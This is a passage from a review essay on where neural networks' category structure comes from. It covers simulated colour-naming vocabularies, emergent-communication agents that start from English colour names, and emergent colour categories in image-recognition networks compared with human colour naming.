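They also concede that most of their models were built for tasks people find useful. In one comparison of 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, the training task explained about 60% of the variation in how widely shared a network's dimensions were. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes, tasks that use human categories, had the most widely shared dimensions. Other differences between the models mattered less, but nearly all the models learned from pictures that people had chosen to take.

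It helps to write down what a data set is. Let p(x) be how often a thing x occurs in the world and s(x) the chance that somebody records it. The network then learns from

q(x) ∝ p(x) s(x)

The reply is right that q contains p, but q also contains s, as the inheritance view holds, and people's categories affect what they choose to record.

Suppose eight equally common kinds of vessel range gradually from an obvious cup (1) to an obvious bowl (8). People photograph kinds 1 to 3 and 6 to 8 whenever they see them, but they photograph 4 and 5, which are hard to call either cups or bowls, only one time in ten. Those two kinds make up a quarter of the vessels but only about 3% of the photographs. A network that groups the photographs by similarity will form two clusters, with a gap where the photographers drew the border between cups and bowls. If a community drew the border between 2 and 3 instead,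 and so rarely photographed those kinds, the gap would be there.

People's choices about what to photograph can make some things rarer in the data, but they can't add things that don't exist. The gap between dogs and cats exists in the world, and it would show up in almost any collection of photographs. The case for inheritance is therefore strongest where the world has no gaps, as with hue. Even for cups, the world's structure and human influence are hard to separate, because people design cups to fit a category they already have.

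### Why the question is hard to test

On the world account, p shaped human categories and also shapes the network through the data. On the inheritance account, p shaped human categories, which then shaped the network through s, the labels and the design. Both accounts predict a match for an ordinary network trained on ordinary photographs. The inheritance account is also as hard to refute as the world account, because any failure to match could mean that too little of the human categories reached the network. An experiment to separate the two accounts has to break the link between p and everything people added to it.

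One way to test whether the match comes from human data is to vary the training images while holding the architecture and training objective constant, as Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) propose in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They mention image sets such as recordings from cameras on infants' heads and pictures with every face blurred. Their own networks, trained on ImageNet, developed units that respond selectively to faces, scenes, words and bodies, but very few for bodies, perhaps because ImageNet has too little variety in how people stand and interact. Infants don't compose their views around nameable objects, so categories that still emerge from head-camera video owe little to photographers' choices, while those that shift or vanish probably owe more. The video would still show homes full of manufactured objects, though,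 so the test is more informative about animals and plants than about objects such as cups.

The other way is to change the world and keep the pipeline. Harris and colleagues' hue shift was a partial test of this. It can separate data from design but not p from s, because shifting every photograph also shifts whatever the photographers selected. A researcher could separate both pairs by simulating a world in which vessels are common everywhere except between 2 and 3, recording them at random, and training on them with the usual input features, pretrained image model and request for two groups. If the network's border moves to the new gap, it follows the simulated world. If the border stays between 4 and 5, where human photographers had put it, then something in the pipeline already contained the human category, most likely the pretrained image model.

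## Whether efficient colour vocabularies are also human-like

Researchers have compared these explanations most closely on colour, where most of the evidence for the communication account concerns efficiency. Networks that play colour games develop vocabularies near the IB limit, as human languages do. But equally efficient vocabularies can divide colours quite differently, and a vocabulary is human-like only if its categories roughly match those of some human language. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledged that their networks' categories differed somewhat from human ones. Tucker and colleagues' networks came closer, but they were trained on an objective derived from the IB one. Carlsson and colleagues asked whether a process that does not use the IB could produce vocabularies that are both efficient and human-like.

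### Random vocabularies near the limit

They first checked how much efficiency shows, by making vocabularies that nobody had ever learned or used. For each one, they picked between 3 and 10 chips at random to be the centres of the words. The probability of calling chip c by word w is

S(w|c) ∝ exp(−η d²)

where d is the CIELAB distance from the chip to the word's centre. The number η, which they also drew at random for each vocabulary, sets how sharp the borders are. Suppose two words have centres 50 units apart, and a chip between them lies 20 units from one and 30 from the other. At the lowest η in the study, the nearer word gets the chip 62% of the time, and at the highest, 92%. Carlsson and colleagues made 100 of these "Gaussian systems" for each number of words, all with a complexity inside the range of the WCS languages (0.84 to 2.65 bits).

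All 800 systems were close to the IB limit, and on the whole they were closer to it than the human languages were. To test how human-like the systems were, Carlsson and colleagues found the WCS language nearest to each one by gNID, the version of NID for graded naming. They set the threshold for dissimilarity at 0.29, the smallest distance among three example pairs in which the system looked clearly unlike the language. By this standard, 38% of the Gaussian systems resembled no language in the survey. These systems were also more efficient than the human languages and, if anything, slightly more efficient than the Gaussian systems that did resemble a language (p = 0.019, one-sided).

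This doesn't contradict the rotation test, in which real languages were usually more efficient than their rotated versions. The test shows that a language's borders are well placed given the size and shape of its categories, but not that they are the only well-placed borders.

The same figures also show how easily a vocabulary can count as human-like. If 38% of the random systems were dissimilar to every language, the other 62% were within 0.29 of at least one. With 110 languages to compare against, a random system is usually fairly similar to one of them, so a network that reaches this level of similarity has done no better than most random systems.

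The direction of the comparison also matters. Tucker and colleagues compared each language with the nearest network vocabulary, which tests whether the networks can produce a vocabulary close to that of every language but doesn't penalize them for also producing vocabularies that no human community uses. Carlsson and colleagues compared each artificial vocabulary with the nearest language. This penalizes vocabularies unlike any human one, but a model that produced the same human-like vocabulary every time would score well.

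### Learning from elders and talking to peers

They propose that human-like vocabularies come from iterated learning and communication together. Each new speaker learns from 300 colour–word pairs that the previous speaker produced, except the first, who learns from random names. The speaker then plays Kågebäck and colleagues' game with a new listener while both adjust their weights. The listener guesses a chip out of all 330 and gets a higher reward for a closer guess. Because the 300 pairs can repeat a chip, a new speaker sees at most about 197 of the 330 chips on average and has to generalize to the rest.

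Carlsson and colleagues ran 100 chains for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 words, and another 100 with up to 100 words available. A chain ended when complexity and accuracy had varied by less than 0.1 bits over ten generations, or after 250 generations. The final vocabularies had a median efficiency loss of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.09 for the Gaussian systems. All fell within the human range of complexity, even when up to 100 words were available. They also tended to resemble some WCS language more closely than the Gaussian systems did.

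A second experiment is better evidence that the process itself makes vocabularies more human-like. Carlsson and colleagues started chains from the 302 dissimilar Gaussian systems, which were already efficient. By the end, the average distance to the nearest WCS language had fallen from 0.38 to 0.25, while the median efficiency loss had fallen only from 0.09 to 0.07. The small gain in efficiency can't account for much of the move toward human languages.

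They then removed one half of the process at a time.

| What each generation does | Complexity of the final vocabularies |
|---|---|
| Learns from the last generation and plays the game | Within the human range |
| Only learns from the last generation | Tends to be below the human range; about 6% end with one word for everything |
| Only plays the game (a single generation) | Extends well above the human range |

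The chains that only learned still produced quite efficient vocabularies, even though no listener ever rewarded them for being understood. Earlier experiments with people had led to a dispute about how learning does this. Carstensen and colleagues found in 2015 that chains of human learners made vocabularies more informative, while Carr and colleagues argued in 2020 that learning mainly makes them simpler, which sometimes makes them more informative too. In the eight-item example, a learner who gives similar items the same word will turn the scrambled system into the tidy one, raising accuracy from 0.69 to 1.5 bits although nobody was trying to communicate better. Carlsson and colleagues think their results support Carr's view. In a preprint of the study, they add that the complexity penalty in Tucker and colleagues' objective may be unnecessary, because transmission already favours simple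 vocabularies.

The comparison of the three variants is less conclusive than it seems, though. Carlsson and colleagues compare all three by complexity and efficiency, but give the distance to human languages only for the full process. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence that human levels of complexity, rather than human-likeness in general, need both halves of the process. Even that conclusion depends on the communication game. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks had no predecessors to learn from and still stopped at low complexity, probably in part because their listener had to rule out only one distractor, whereas a listener who must find one chip among 330 always benefits from a finer word.

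The simulation also uses human data through Zaslavsky and colleagues' estimate of communicative need, which sets how often each chip comes up in every phase. The Gaussian systems did not use this estimate, and every chip was equally likely to be a centre. Some of the gain in human-likeness could therefore come from the estimate, and rerunning the chains with all chips equally likely to come up would show how much.

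### Vocabularies with three or four words

Small vocabularies give the best reason to think that history matters. The optimal three-word IB system looks unlike the three-word languages in the WCS, and three is the only vocabulary size at which the theory's prediction clearly differs from the survey data. Carlsson and colleagues found two clusters among the three-word results of their chains. The larger one resembled real three-word languages, and the smaller one resembled the optimal system, which no surveyed language has. They suggest that the human system is a local optimum, better than similar systems but not the best overall, and that learning and use reach it more easily than the best one.

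If that's right, a language's colour words depend on how they evolved as well as on how well they work. The chains don't always evolve as human languages do, however. With four words, 93% of them ended in clusters that correspond fairly well to a WCS language and to the optimal system. The other 7% ended with a blue word and a green word but no clear word for dark colours, a combination that no language in the survey has.

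Carlsson and colleagues' example of a real three-word system is Nafaanra, spoken in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes fieldwork by Zaslavsky and colleagues that compared the language at two points 40 years apart. Nafaanra had gained more and finer colour words and was still close to the IB limit. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that without any pressure for efficiency, the language might have drifted away from the limit. But the Gaussian systems show that many different systems lie close to the limit, so any change that kept the categories compact could have left Nafaanra about as efficient as before. It would be more informative to know whether the new words were added where the chains would have added them.

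### Convex categories

Another possible explanation is that people prefer convex categories because they are easier to learn. Carlsson and colleagues measured a category's convexity as the share of chips inside its convex hull that belong to the category. The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all the category's members. In the row of eight items, the category {2,4} scores two thirds because its hull also contains item 3. When categories are weighted by size, the scrambled system scores 0.62 and the tidy one scores 1.

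Carlsson and colleagues also tested a vocabulary that divides the colour chart into vertical stripes, so that each word covers a band of hues from the palest to the darkest. The stripes were slightly more convex than the WCS languages and about as easy for a new speaker to learn. The Gaussian systems were also at least as convex and as learnable as the real languages. But the stripes were not especially efficient, presumably because a single word covers both a pale pink and a dark red. So neither convexity nor ease of learning separates human vocabularies from artificial ones. They conclude that convexity may be necessary for human-like categories but is not sufficient, and report that Peter Gärdenfors and Gerhard Jäger, who both argued for the importance of convexity, are comfortable with that conclusion.

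Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik review later work that compares convexity with efficiency directly. Koshevoy and Szymanik found that more convex systems tend to lie closer to the efficiency limit, using different definitions of complexity and cost from the IB ones. Imel and Zaslavsky found that neither property implies the other, and that efficiency is better at distinguishing real colour systems from hypothetical variants, with convexity adding little. The two findings are compatible, because convexity can correlate with efficiency across a wide range of systems without helping to distinguish a real language from a close variant.

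### Agents that start with English

Carlsson and colleagues' agents see only the colour they are naming and talk to a single partner. People choose colour words partly by what else they can see. They might call a dark green chip *green* beside a red one and *olive* beside a lighter green. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) gave their agents this kind of context and a human language to begin with.

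Their agents learned from 12,400 rounds of a game between English speakers, in which one person named a target colour chip in a single word and the other picked it out from two distractors. The speaker network learned to produce the human names, and the listener network learned to find the chip from the name. The two networks were then trained with REINFORCE as they played the game with each other on new sets of colours for which there were no human names.

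Zhang and colleagues measured how precise a word is with a score from Gualdoni and Boleda's *Why do objects have many names?* (2024). The score is the inverse of the average CIELAB distance between pairs of chips that share the word, so a word for a narrow range of colours scores high. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether speakers used more precise words when the nearest distractor was more similar to the target. English speakers did, and so did the agents, though less strongly, as long as the speaker network could see the distractors.

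Agents that had learned colour names without any context gained this sensitivity to context by playing with a partner. In agents that had already learned it from the human examples, play didn't increase the sensitivity, and in a second experiment play weakened it. The loss was smallest in agents that practised only on hard rounds, with distractors close to the target, and largest in those that practised only on easy rounds. Play more clearly improved the agents' success and vocabulary. Agents that could see the context in both stages went from an average of 12.7 colour words to 34.5, compared with 49 in the English data.

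But their words drifted from their English meanings. Zhang and colleagues measured this drift as the distance in CIELAB between the average colour an agent calls by a word and the average colour English speakers call by it. The distance rose from 20.3 units before play to 47.3 after. In easy rounds, common words such as *green* and *red* often kept their use. In hard rounds, one chip's name changed from *olive* to *purple*, and another's from *brown* to *teal*. The game rewards any word that the partner interprets correctly, whether or not an English speaker would, so nothing holds the words to their English meanings once the human examples stop.

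### Rare words and more listeners

In a follow-up, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) found that many of the categories were far from convex, with a single word covering scattered patches of colour. They considered two causes. A speaker with one partner might settle on word uses that work only for that pair, or the agents might never have learned the rarer words properly, since the most common word in the English data has 2,585 examples and the average word only 328.

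To test the second possibility, they duplicated the examples of rare words until each word had at least 100, or in other runs 200. To test the first, they had the speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners in turn, each of which had separately learned the English names, while keeping the total amount of play the same. The table gives some of the results, each an average over ten runs. (The drift figures are lower than in 2025, perhaps because the researchers also changed how they represented and sampled colours.)

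| Training | Words used | Average precision | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 13.6 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Then play with 1 listener | 31.8 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| 1 listener, rare words raised to 200 | 42.6 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| 5 listeners, rare words raised to 100 | 31.4 | 2.49 | 0.30 | 37.4 |
| 30 listeners | 21.7 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 30 listeners, rare words raised to 100 | 29.7 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
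| English speakers | 49.0 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

With a single listener, extra practice on rare words gave the agents more words and less drift, but made their categories slightly less convex. Poor learning of rare words was therefore not the main reason for the scattered categories. Adding listeners made categories more convex. Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with rare words raised to 100 the best combination overall.

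That choice depends on how much weight convexity gets. The combination of one listener and rare words raised to 200 came closer than the preferred combination to English speakers in number of words and precision, and it drifted less. It did worse only on convexity, scoring 0.12 below humans, while the preferred combination scored 0.05 above them.

### What the missing baselines would change

The human convexity score of 0.32 is surprisingly low, since human colour categories are thought to be convex. Carlsson and colleagues found the WCS languages highly convex, but they first gave each chip its most common name and weighted large categories more heavily. The follow-up used people's individual answers and counted every word equally. With individual answers, one person who calls an odd colour *teal* stretches the hull of *teal* over many colours that other people call something else. A score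 close to 0.32 therefore means that an agent's words overlap and include outlying colours about as much as people's do, which isn't quite the same as having human-like categories.

The study doesn't report chance-level convexity scores. If 30 equally common words were scattered at random over thousands of colours, each word's hull would cover nearly the whole space, but the word would apply to only about a thirtieth of the colours, for a score of about 0.03. By that standard, even the least convex agents, at 0.20, have grouped similar colours together. The score also depends on the number of words, since a single word for everything scores 1, and agents with more listeners used fewer words. Among conditions with about 30 words, convexity still rises from 0.24 with one listener to 0.30 with five and 0.37 with thirty. More listeners therefore do seem to increase convexity, although the one-listener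 agents in that comparison had no extra practice on rare words.

A baseline that rotated an agent's whole vocabulary around the hue circle would show something else. If *red* covered the yellows and *yellow* the greens, the number of words would stay the same, and precision and convexity would hardly change. Of the four measures in the table, only drift depends on where the categories are. A colour 50 units from grey moves about 27 units when it turns by 31 degrees, and about 49 units when it turns by 59 degrees. The drift in the table is therefore comparable to turning the English vocabulary by between a twelfth and a sixth of the circle, and the larger turn would carry many words into a neighbouring category. Without extra practice on rare words, adding listeners made the vocabulary tidier but increased its drift from 39.7 to 49.2, even though every new listener already knew the English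 names.

The Gaussian systems are already a demanding baseline for Carlsson and colleagues' chains. Rotating the final vocabularies, as Xu and colleagues did for chains of human learners, would also check the categories' positions in colour space.

### Which parts of the pattern efficiency explains

Efficiency explains why colour words cover compact regions, at least when the agents' measure of similarity is human-like, as it is in CIELAB. It doesn't determine which compact regions they cover, because random compact regions are efficient enough, and it doesn't determine how complex the vocabulary is. Transmission, an easy game with discrete words, or an explicit penalty can each keep complexity down, and colour data alone can't show which of these operates in human communities.

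Transmission combined with use is the best available explanation for why category borders fall where human ones do, and for three-word systems it explains them better than the IB optimum does. The support is moderate, because the chains used a human estimate of need and the researchers didn't rotate the results. Having several partners seems to play a narrower role, stopping pairs from developing scattered private categories.

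Agents have learned the specific meanings of English words only from English examples, and they gradually lose those meanings during play. This loss may be partly an artefact of the design, because Zhang and colleagues' agents get no more English examples once play begins, whereas people hear other speakers all their lives. An experiment that kept mixing human examples into the game or, as Carlsson and colleagues did, passed the language to new learners between rounds of play could show whether the drift would stop.

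## Colour categories in vision networks that never talk

In the colour experiments so far, the categories came from a game between two networks or from colour names that a network had to learn. A network trained only to recognise objects in photographs has no partner and never sees a colour label. If it still divides hues into categories, communication isn't necessary for colour categories to form, and people could have had the categories before they had words for them.

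Some evidence from humans and other animals suggests that colour categories may not depend on language. Infants who can't yet talk pay more attention to a colour change that crosses a category border than to one that doesn't. Several animal species treat colours categorically, though researchers found no colour categories in baboons. A patient known as RDS can sort colours into categories despite having trouble naming them. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) asked whether such categories could be a side effect of learning to recognise objects.

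### Moving the training colours

Neither an object classifier nor a pigeon can report where red ends. An older experiment got around this by training pigeons to match colours to one of three samples and then showing them new colours. The hues at which the birds switched from one sample to another stayed about the same when the experimenters changed the training colours. If the birds had simply chosen the nearest sample, those hues would have shifted.

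De Vries and colleagues adapted this method for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

1. They replaced the network's output layer, which picks one of the 1,000 classes, with a new layer that had between 4 and 9 outputs. They kept all the other weights fixed.
2. They trained the new layer on images of the word "color", printed in a single hue on a grey background. Each output stood for a narrow band of hues. The bands were evenly spaced around the hue circle and together covered a fifth of it.
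3. They tested the network on 100 hues from the whole circle, with 60 images of each, and noted the most frequent answer for every hue. A border is a place where this answer changes.
4. They shifted all the bands slightly and trained another output layer. They did this 150 times for each number of bands, which made 900 output layers in all.

Because the other weights never changed, the new layer could use only the colour distinctions that the network already had.

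Suppose six bands are centred at 0, 60, 120 degrees and so on. If the network represents hue continuously, it should assign each hue to the nearest band, and the border between the first two bands should lie at 30 degrees. Moving the bands by 20 degrees should move the border to 50. But if the network has a category that ends at 40 degrees, the border should be at 40 in both cases.

Most borders stayed roughly where they were. When de Vries and colleagues added up the results for all numbers of bands, the borders clustered in seven or eight places. A peak-finding algorithm identified seven borders, which divide the hue circle into seven regions.

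To measure how stable the borders were, the researchers compared the answers for two positions of the bands and found how far one set had to shift along the hue circle to best fit the other. If the borders don't move, the best shift is close to zero. They compared the distribution of these shifts with two simulations. In the categorical simulation, a new network learned the seven regions directly, and in the continuous one, the borders moved with the bands. The observed distribution overlapped 74% with the categorical simulation and 48% with the continuous one.

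The real results differed significantly from both simulations. De Vries and colleagues attribute the difference from the categorical simulation to noise, since a network trained directly on colour categories should represent them more cleanly than one trained on objects. That seems reasonable, but the 48% overlap with the continuous simulation means that some borders could also drift. The percentages measure only stability. The categorical simulation learned the regions that the experiment had found, so a network with seven stable regions quite unlike human colour categories could have scored just as well.

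### Ruling out brightness and other artefacts

The hues came from the HSV colour space at full saturation and brightness. Perceived lightness still varies with hue in that space (a pure yellow looks much lighter than a pure blue), so the network might have been sorting the words by lightness. De Vries and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with distracting elements and backgrounds of varying luminance, and the borders were similar, though not identical. A different hue circle, taken from a single plane of RGB space, also gave categories, but noisier ones. Three deeper networks of the same family (ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) had borders in similar places, and the researchers also tested several unrelated architectures to check that the result wasn't peculiar to ResNets.

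Another check used a different definition of a category, based on what psychologists call categorical perception. People generally find it easier to tell apart two colours from different categories than two equally different colours from the same one. Researchers often measure this effect by reaction time, which networks don't have, so de Vries and colleagues used speed of learning. They chose seven borders at random and trained the output layer to treat two thin slices of hue, one just inside each end of a region between neighbouring borders, as a single class. The layer should learn this faster if the region lies within one of the network's categories than if a category border runs through it.

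Testing every possible set of borders would have taken too long, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm. They started with 100 random sets and gave each one three passes through the training data. The ten sets that the network learned best survived unchanged, and the algorithm bred 90 new ones by recombining borders, mostly from the more successful sets. After 40 generations, all 12 runs of the algorithm had settled on borders close to those of the first experiment, except for the one between green and turquoise. The first experiment hadn't found a sharp peak there either, and human observers also disagree most about that border. Because the number of borders was set at seven in advance, the result confirms their positions but not their number.

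The borders also mattered in more complicated images. In one experiment, de Vries and colleagues coloured hand-drawn sketches of 14 kinds of object, such as apples, dogs and school buses, using training hues from one of the seven colour regions for each kind, with two kinds per region. The retrained network reliably recognised an object in other hues from the same region, but in most cases its performance fell steeply beyond the region's borders. It apparently used colour to distinguish objects from different regions and shape to distinguish the two kinds within a region.

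### Are the borders human?

Ten people, including two who co-wrote the paper, did a version of the same task on an iPad. A coloured ring appeared in the middle of the screen with seven coloured discs around it, and the observer tapped the disc closest in colour to the ring. Each observer did 1,225 trials, one for each combination of 35 ring colours and 35 positions of the seven discs on the hue circle. The observers' category borders also stayed mostly in place as the disc colours changed. For both the people and the network, the regions between red and yellow were narrow and the green region was the widest.

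The likeness between the two sets of borders is less striking than it looks in a plot, because two unrelated systems with seven categories each would also seem to agree fairly well. Seven evenly spaced borders lie about 51 degrees apart. If we rotated one such set at random against another, each border would be on average 13 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other set, and never more than 26. De Vries and colleagues used random rotations to show that the observers' borders agreed with each other (p < 10⁻⁶). The same test between the observers and the network would show how much of the resemblance is due to chance.

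The unequal widths are harder to explain by chance. Each step on this hue circle changes just one of the three RGB channels, always by the same amount. Going from red to yellow adds green light, and going from green to cyan adds blue light. The input format therefore doesn't offer an obvious explanation for why the network divides one stretch finely and the other coarsely. The difference presumably comes from what the network learned from photographs, and people show the same difference.

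### Why learning objects might create colour borders

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, offer a mechanism based on a theory of classification in general, not colour specifically. A small error in representing an input far inside a category doesn't affect its classification, but the same error near a border can. To make few mistakes, a learner should therefore represent inputs near borders more precisely.

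For an input x that varies along one dimension, they show that good classification requires a low value of

½ ∫ p(x) F_cat(x) / F_code(x) dx

Here p(x) is how often x occurs, F_cat(x) measures how quickly the category probabilities change around x, and F_code(x) measures how strongly the network's internal response changes there. Both F_cat and F_code are Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to a small change in a parameter. Where F_code is large, the representation is stretched, so two neighbouring inputs end up far apart in it.

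If there are two categories, and the probability P of the first rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, then F_cat is proportional to P(1 − P). This product is 0.25 at the border, where P is 0.5, and about 0.01 where P is 0.99. If the network were equally sensitive at both places, the border would add 25 times as much to the cost. Training should therefore stretch the representation around the border, and a network with limited capacity has to compress it elsewhere.

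Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made series of images that change gradually from one class into another. After training, the networks' representations of neighbouring images differed more near the border between classes than well inside a class. This happened in small networks, networks that read handwritten digits, and deep networks trained on photographs. The effect was stronger in deeper layers.

For hue, the theory needs an extra step, because ImageNet's classes are kinds of object rather than colours. Colour helps to tell ImageNet's oranges from its lemons, so learning those classes should stretch the representation between orange and yellow. If many pairs of classes differ across the same hues, the stretching will accumulate there and create a colour border, but if the useful differences are spread evenly around the hue circle, no border will form. One could test this by counting how many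 pairs of classes each hue helps to separate and checking whether the counts are highest at the seven borders.

A simpler possibility is that the borders follow the colours that occur in the photographs. De Vries and colleagues applied a clustering algorithm to the colours in ImageNet and concluded that representing the distribution of these colours efficiently might partly explain the borders. If so, the borders would depend less on the labels than on the colours in the photographs.

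### What the scene control shows

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures, de Vries and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 architecture on ImageNet photographs for a different task, telling natural scenes from man-made ones. Some of this network's borders also stayed in place when the bands moved, but they didn't divide the hue circle as people do. The architecture and the source of the images were the same, so they can't be enough on their own to produce human-like colour categories, and the task must matter too.

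The researchers take this as evidence of a link between colour categories and object recognition in particular. But a "natural" or "man-made" label carries at most one bit, compared with about 10 for an ImageNet class, so the scene network may have lacked human-like colour categories because its task required few distinctions of any kind. Mehta and Bonner's results make this explanation less certain, since their networks became brain-like after learning only eight classes, but those classes came from the representations of a trained network. A fairer control would have used 1,000 kinds of scene.

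Akbarinia (2025), who also worked on the 2022 study, ran an experiment closer to that control in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*. He compared 24 networks from a collection called Taskonomy. All used the same encoder architecture (ResNet-50) and were trained on the same roughly four million images, mostly of indoor scenes, but each learned a different task.

He trained a linear layer on each frozen network to find the odd one out among four images, three showing a shape in one colour and one showing it in another. The training colours were random, so this taught the layer nothing about categories. He then gave it trials with no right answer, in which two images showed the same test colour and the other two showed typical colours from two categories, such as red and orange. If the layer picked orange, he counted that as a vote for red. He repeated this for every pair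 of eight colour categories and thousands of shapes to assign each colour chip a category, then compared the results with human colour names from two earlier studies.

The best Taskonomy network agreed with people on 82% of chips and the worst on 16%. Guessing among the eight categories would give 12.5%. Networks trained on semantic tasks, including scene classification and object recognition, did best. Networks trained on three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, were moderately human-like. Networks trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise or reproducing an image, were close to chance. Akbarinia concludes that object recognition has no unique connection with colour categories.

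The failure of the two-dimensional tasks makes sense, because a network that has to reproduce every pixel loses accuracy if it treats different greens as the same. It's less clear why estimating depth should favour categories. Akbarinia suggests that separating foreground objects from the background plays a role. Perhaps it helps to treat the slightly different shades on one surface as a single colour.

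### How much of the result is human choice

The inheritance view could also explain the 2022 result. The network never learned a colour word, but people chose its 1,000 object classes, and some of those classes are easier to tell apart because of the colours people gave the objects. School buses, one of the ImageNet classes, are yellow in America because people chose that colour. More generally, manufacturers paint and dye objects in colours that they and their customers already distinguish. If typical reds and blues are more common in shops than the colours between them, the photographs will have gaps in hue that come from human categories, as in the example of the cups and bowls.

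Some ImageNet labels contain colour words, such as "red fox", "grey fox" and "indigo bunting". These are probably a less important influence than the painted objects, because the network doesn't read the names, and red and grey foxes are different species whatever they are called.

The three-dimensional tasks best answer this objection, because a depth map records distances and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as an object. If networks trained on depth develop moderately human-like colour categories, human class labels can't be the whole explanation. But the indoor photographs still show rooms that people painted and furnished. In the reviews published with *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, reviewers asked for other image data sets as well as other architectures, and Akbarinia still names the training data as the important factor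 left to explore.

### Networks that learned from captions

If vision alone accounts for colour categories, networks that also learned from language should not have more human-like categories. Akbarinia tested this with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together to match photographs with their captions. He compared two versions of CLIP with two ImageNet networks of the same architectures.

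| What assigns a category to each chip | Agreement with human names |
|---|---|
| Guessing among eight categories | 12.5% |
| Distance to the typical colours in plain RGB | 68% |
| ImageNet network, ResNet-50 | 68% |
| The better of the two ImageNet networks | 76% |
| CLIP, image network only | up to 89% |
| CLIP, with its text network | up to 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision explains roughly 80% of human colour categories and that language accounts for the rest. The baseline in the second row makes the claim about vision hard to accept as it stands. It gives each chip the category of the nearest typical colour, using the same RGB values the networks receive, and it agrees with human categories as well as the ResNet-50 trained on objects does. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the eight typical colours, which the method takes from human categories. Vision training adds at most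 a few points in this test, at least for the ImageNet networks.

He replies that the baseline is much less confident. When he counted only results above a confidence threshold, its accuracy fell to a third, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. But a plain distance measure produces many near ties between neighbouring categories, so it would fail this test even if its borders were perfect. The result shows that the networks' categories are sharper than the baseline's, but not that their borders are better placed. The two studies complement each other here, because the 2022 study's shifting bands used no typical colours and let the borders fall anywhere.

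The gap between CLIP and the ImageNet networks is also hard to attribute to language alone. Captions contain colour words, but CLIP also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, which may have contributed to the gap. Another comparison in the study gives slightly clearer evidence that language matters. Adults name some chips more consistently than others, and this pattern correlates at 0.67 between British and German adults. The correlation with people was 0.65 for CLIP's text side and 0.63 for its image side, but only 0.35 for the ImageNet networks, which were trained without captions. The language part also matters in models that answer in words, as *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the language model alters which colour words the system uses.

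It is not yet known how a vision-only system would turn into a language-informed one. In *Alignment and Refinement*, a Vision Sciences Society poster, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) hypothesise that simple categorisation schemes develop into complex ones in two complementary ways, alignment and refinement.

These results are also in some tension with the proposed mechanism. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that category effects grow with depth, so colour borders that come from object borders might be expected to be clearest at the end of the network. But in Akbarinia's networks, agreement with human colour names peaked in the middle layers and never in the last one. He suggests that the final stages rely more on other features, since people can recognise an apple by its shape whatever its colour. The 2022 study did find stable borders in the last layer, but it measured whether borders move, not whether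 they match human names. Both findings could hold if colour borders form in the middle layers to help with many tasks and object training then keeps a distorted version of them.

### Similarity that isn't human

A network could also draw its borders where people do and still differ from them in which colours it represents as alike. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) compared people's similarity judgements, collected in an online survey, with the distances between networks' representations. The stimuli were plain coloured squares, stripes in two colours, averages of the images that Google returns for common words, and small photographs from CIFAR-10.

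The image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, differed strikingly from people on every kind of image. Switching the task from classification to segmentation or using a different layer didn't change this much, though deeper layers did somewhat better. A network trained to copy the style of paintings onto other pictures came closer to human judgements, probably because colour matters a lot for that task. The best predictor was a simple wavelet algorithm, which describes an image by 48 numbers that capture patterns at different scales. It beat the image classifiers even when it started from the same RGB values.

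This result may not contradict the 2022 one, because the two studies measured different things. De Vries and colleagues trained a new output layer, which could use whatever colour information the network had and ignore the rest. Nadler and colleagues compared whole representations. In a photograph, colour might be a small part of the representation and shape and texture most of it, so two red things would count as similar only if their shapes were. A trained output layer would recover the colour information that a plain distance would miss.

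That explanation doesn't work for plain squares, which have no shape to interfere. For squares, the categories themselves may be part of the reason. If the network compresses all the greens and stretches the border between green and yellow, distances within green will be too small and distances across the border too large. People's judgements also show category effects, so whether this is a sufficient explanation depends on how much stronger the network's effects are, which would need measuring. In either case, a match in borders is no evidence that the network sees colour as people do. The poor agreement between image models and human colour thresholds fits this.

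### What remains for communication

De Vries and colleagues suggest that communication models may predict human colour categories well because some colours are more useful for recognising objects, whatever part communication plays. Objects tend to have warmer colours than their backgrounds, and people communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. A model that includes how often people need each colour therefore indirectly includes which colours matter for recognising objects.

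This is a fair objection to Carlsson and colleagues' chains, which used an estimate of need inferred from human naming. It is weaker against Chaabouni and colleagues, whose networks saw every chip equally often. Their game explains why a vocabulary is small, which an object classifier can't do because it has no words for colours. Object recognition is a better candidate for explaining where the borders between colour categories fall.

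A defender of the communication account could reply that an object classifier does communicate in a way, because it has to output one of 1,000 discrete labels. De Vries and colleagues accept that the network passes on information about objects, but argue that it never has to convey anything about colours and receives no message in return. The stronger reply is to ask for a test on a network trained without labels. Among the networks tested here, the Taskonomy networks trained on depth come closest to that.

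The evidence from infants is also less straightforward than it seemed. Four of the five colour distinctions that researchers found in infants can be drawn along the axes that the pathway from the eye to the brain uses to encode colour, so they may come from early vision, before the processing of objects. Akbarinia found no categories in the first layer of any of his networks, so the networks and the infants may have similar category borders for different reasons.

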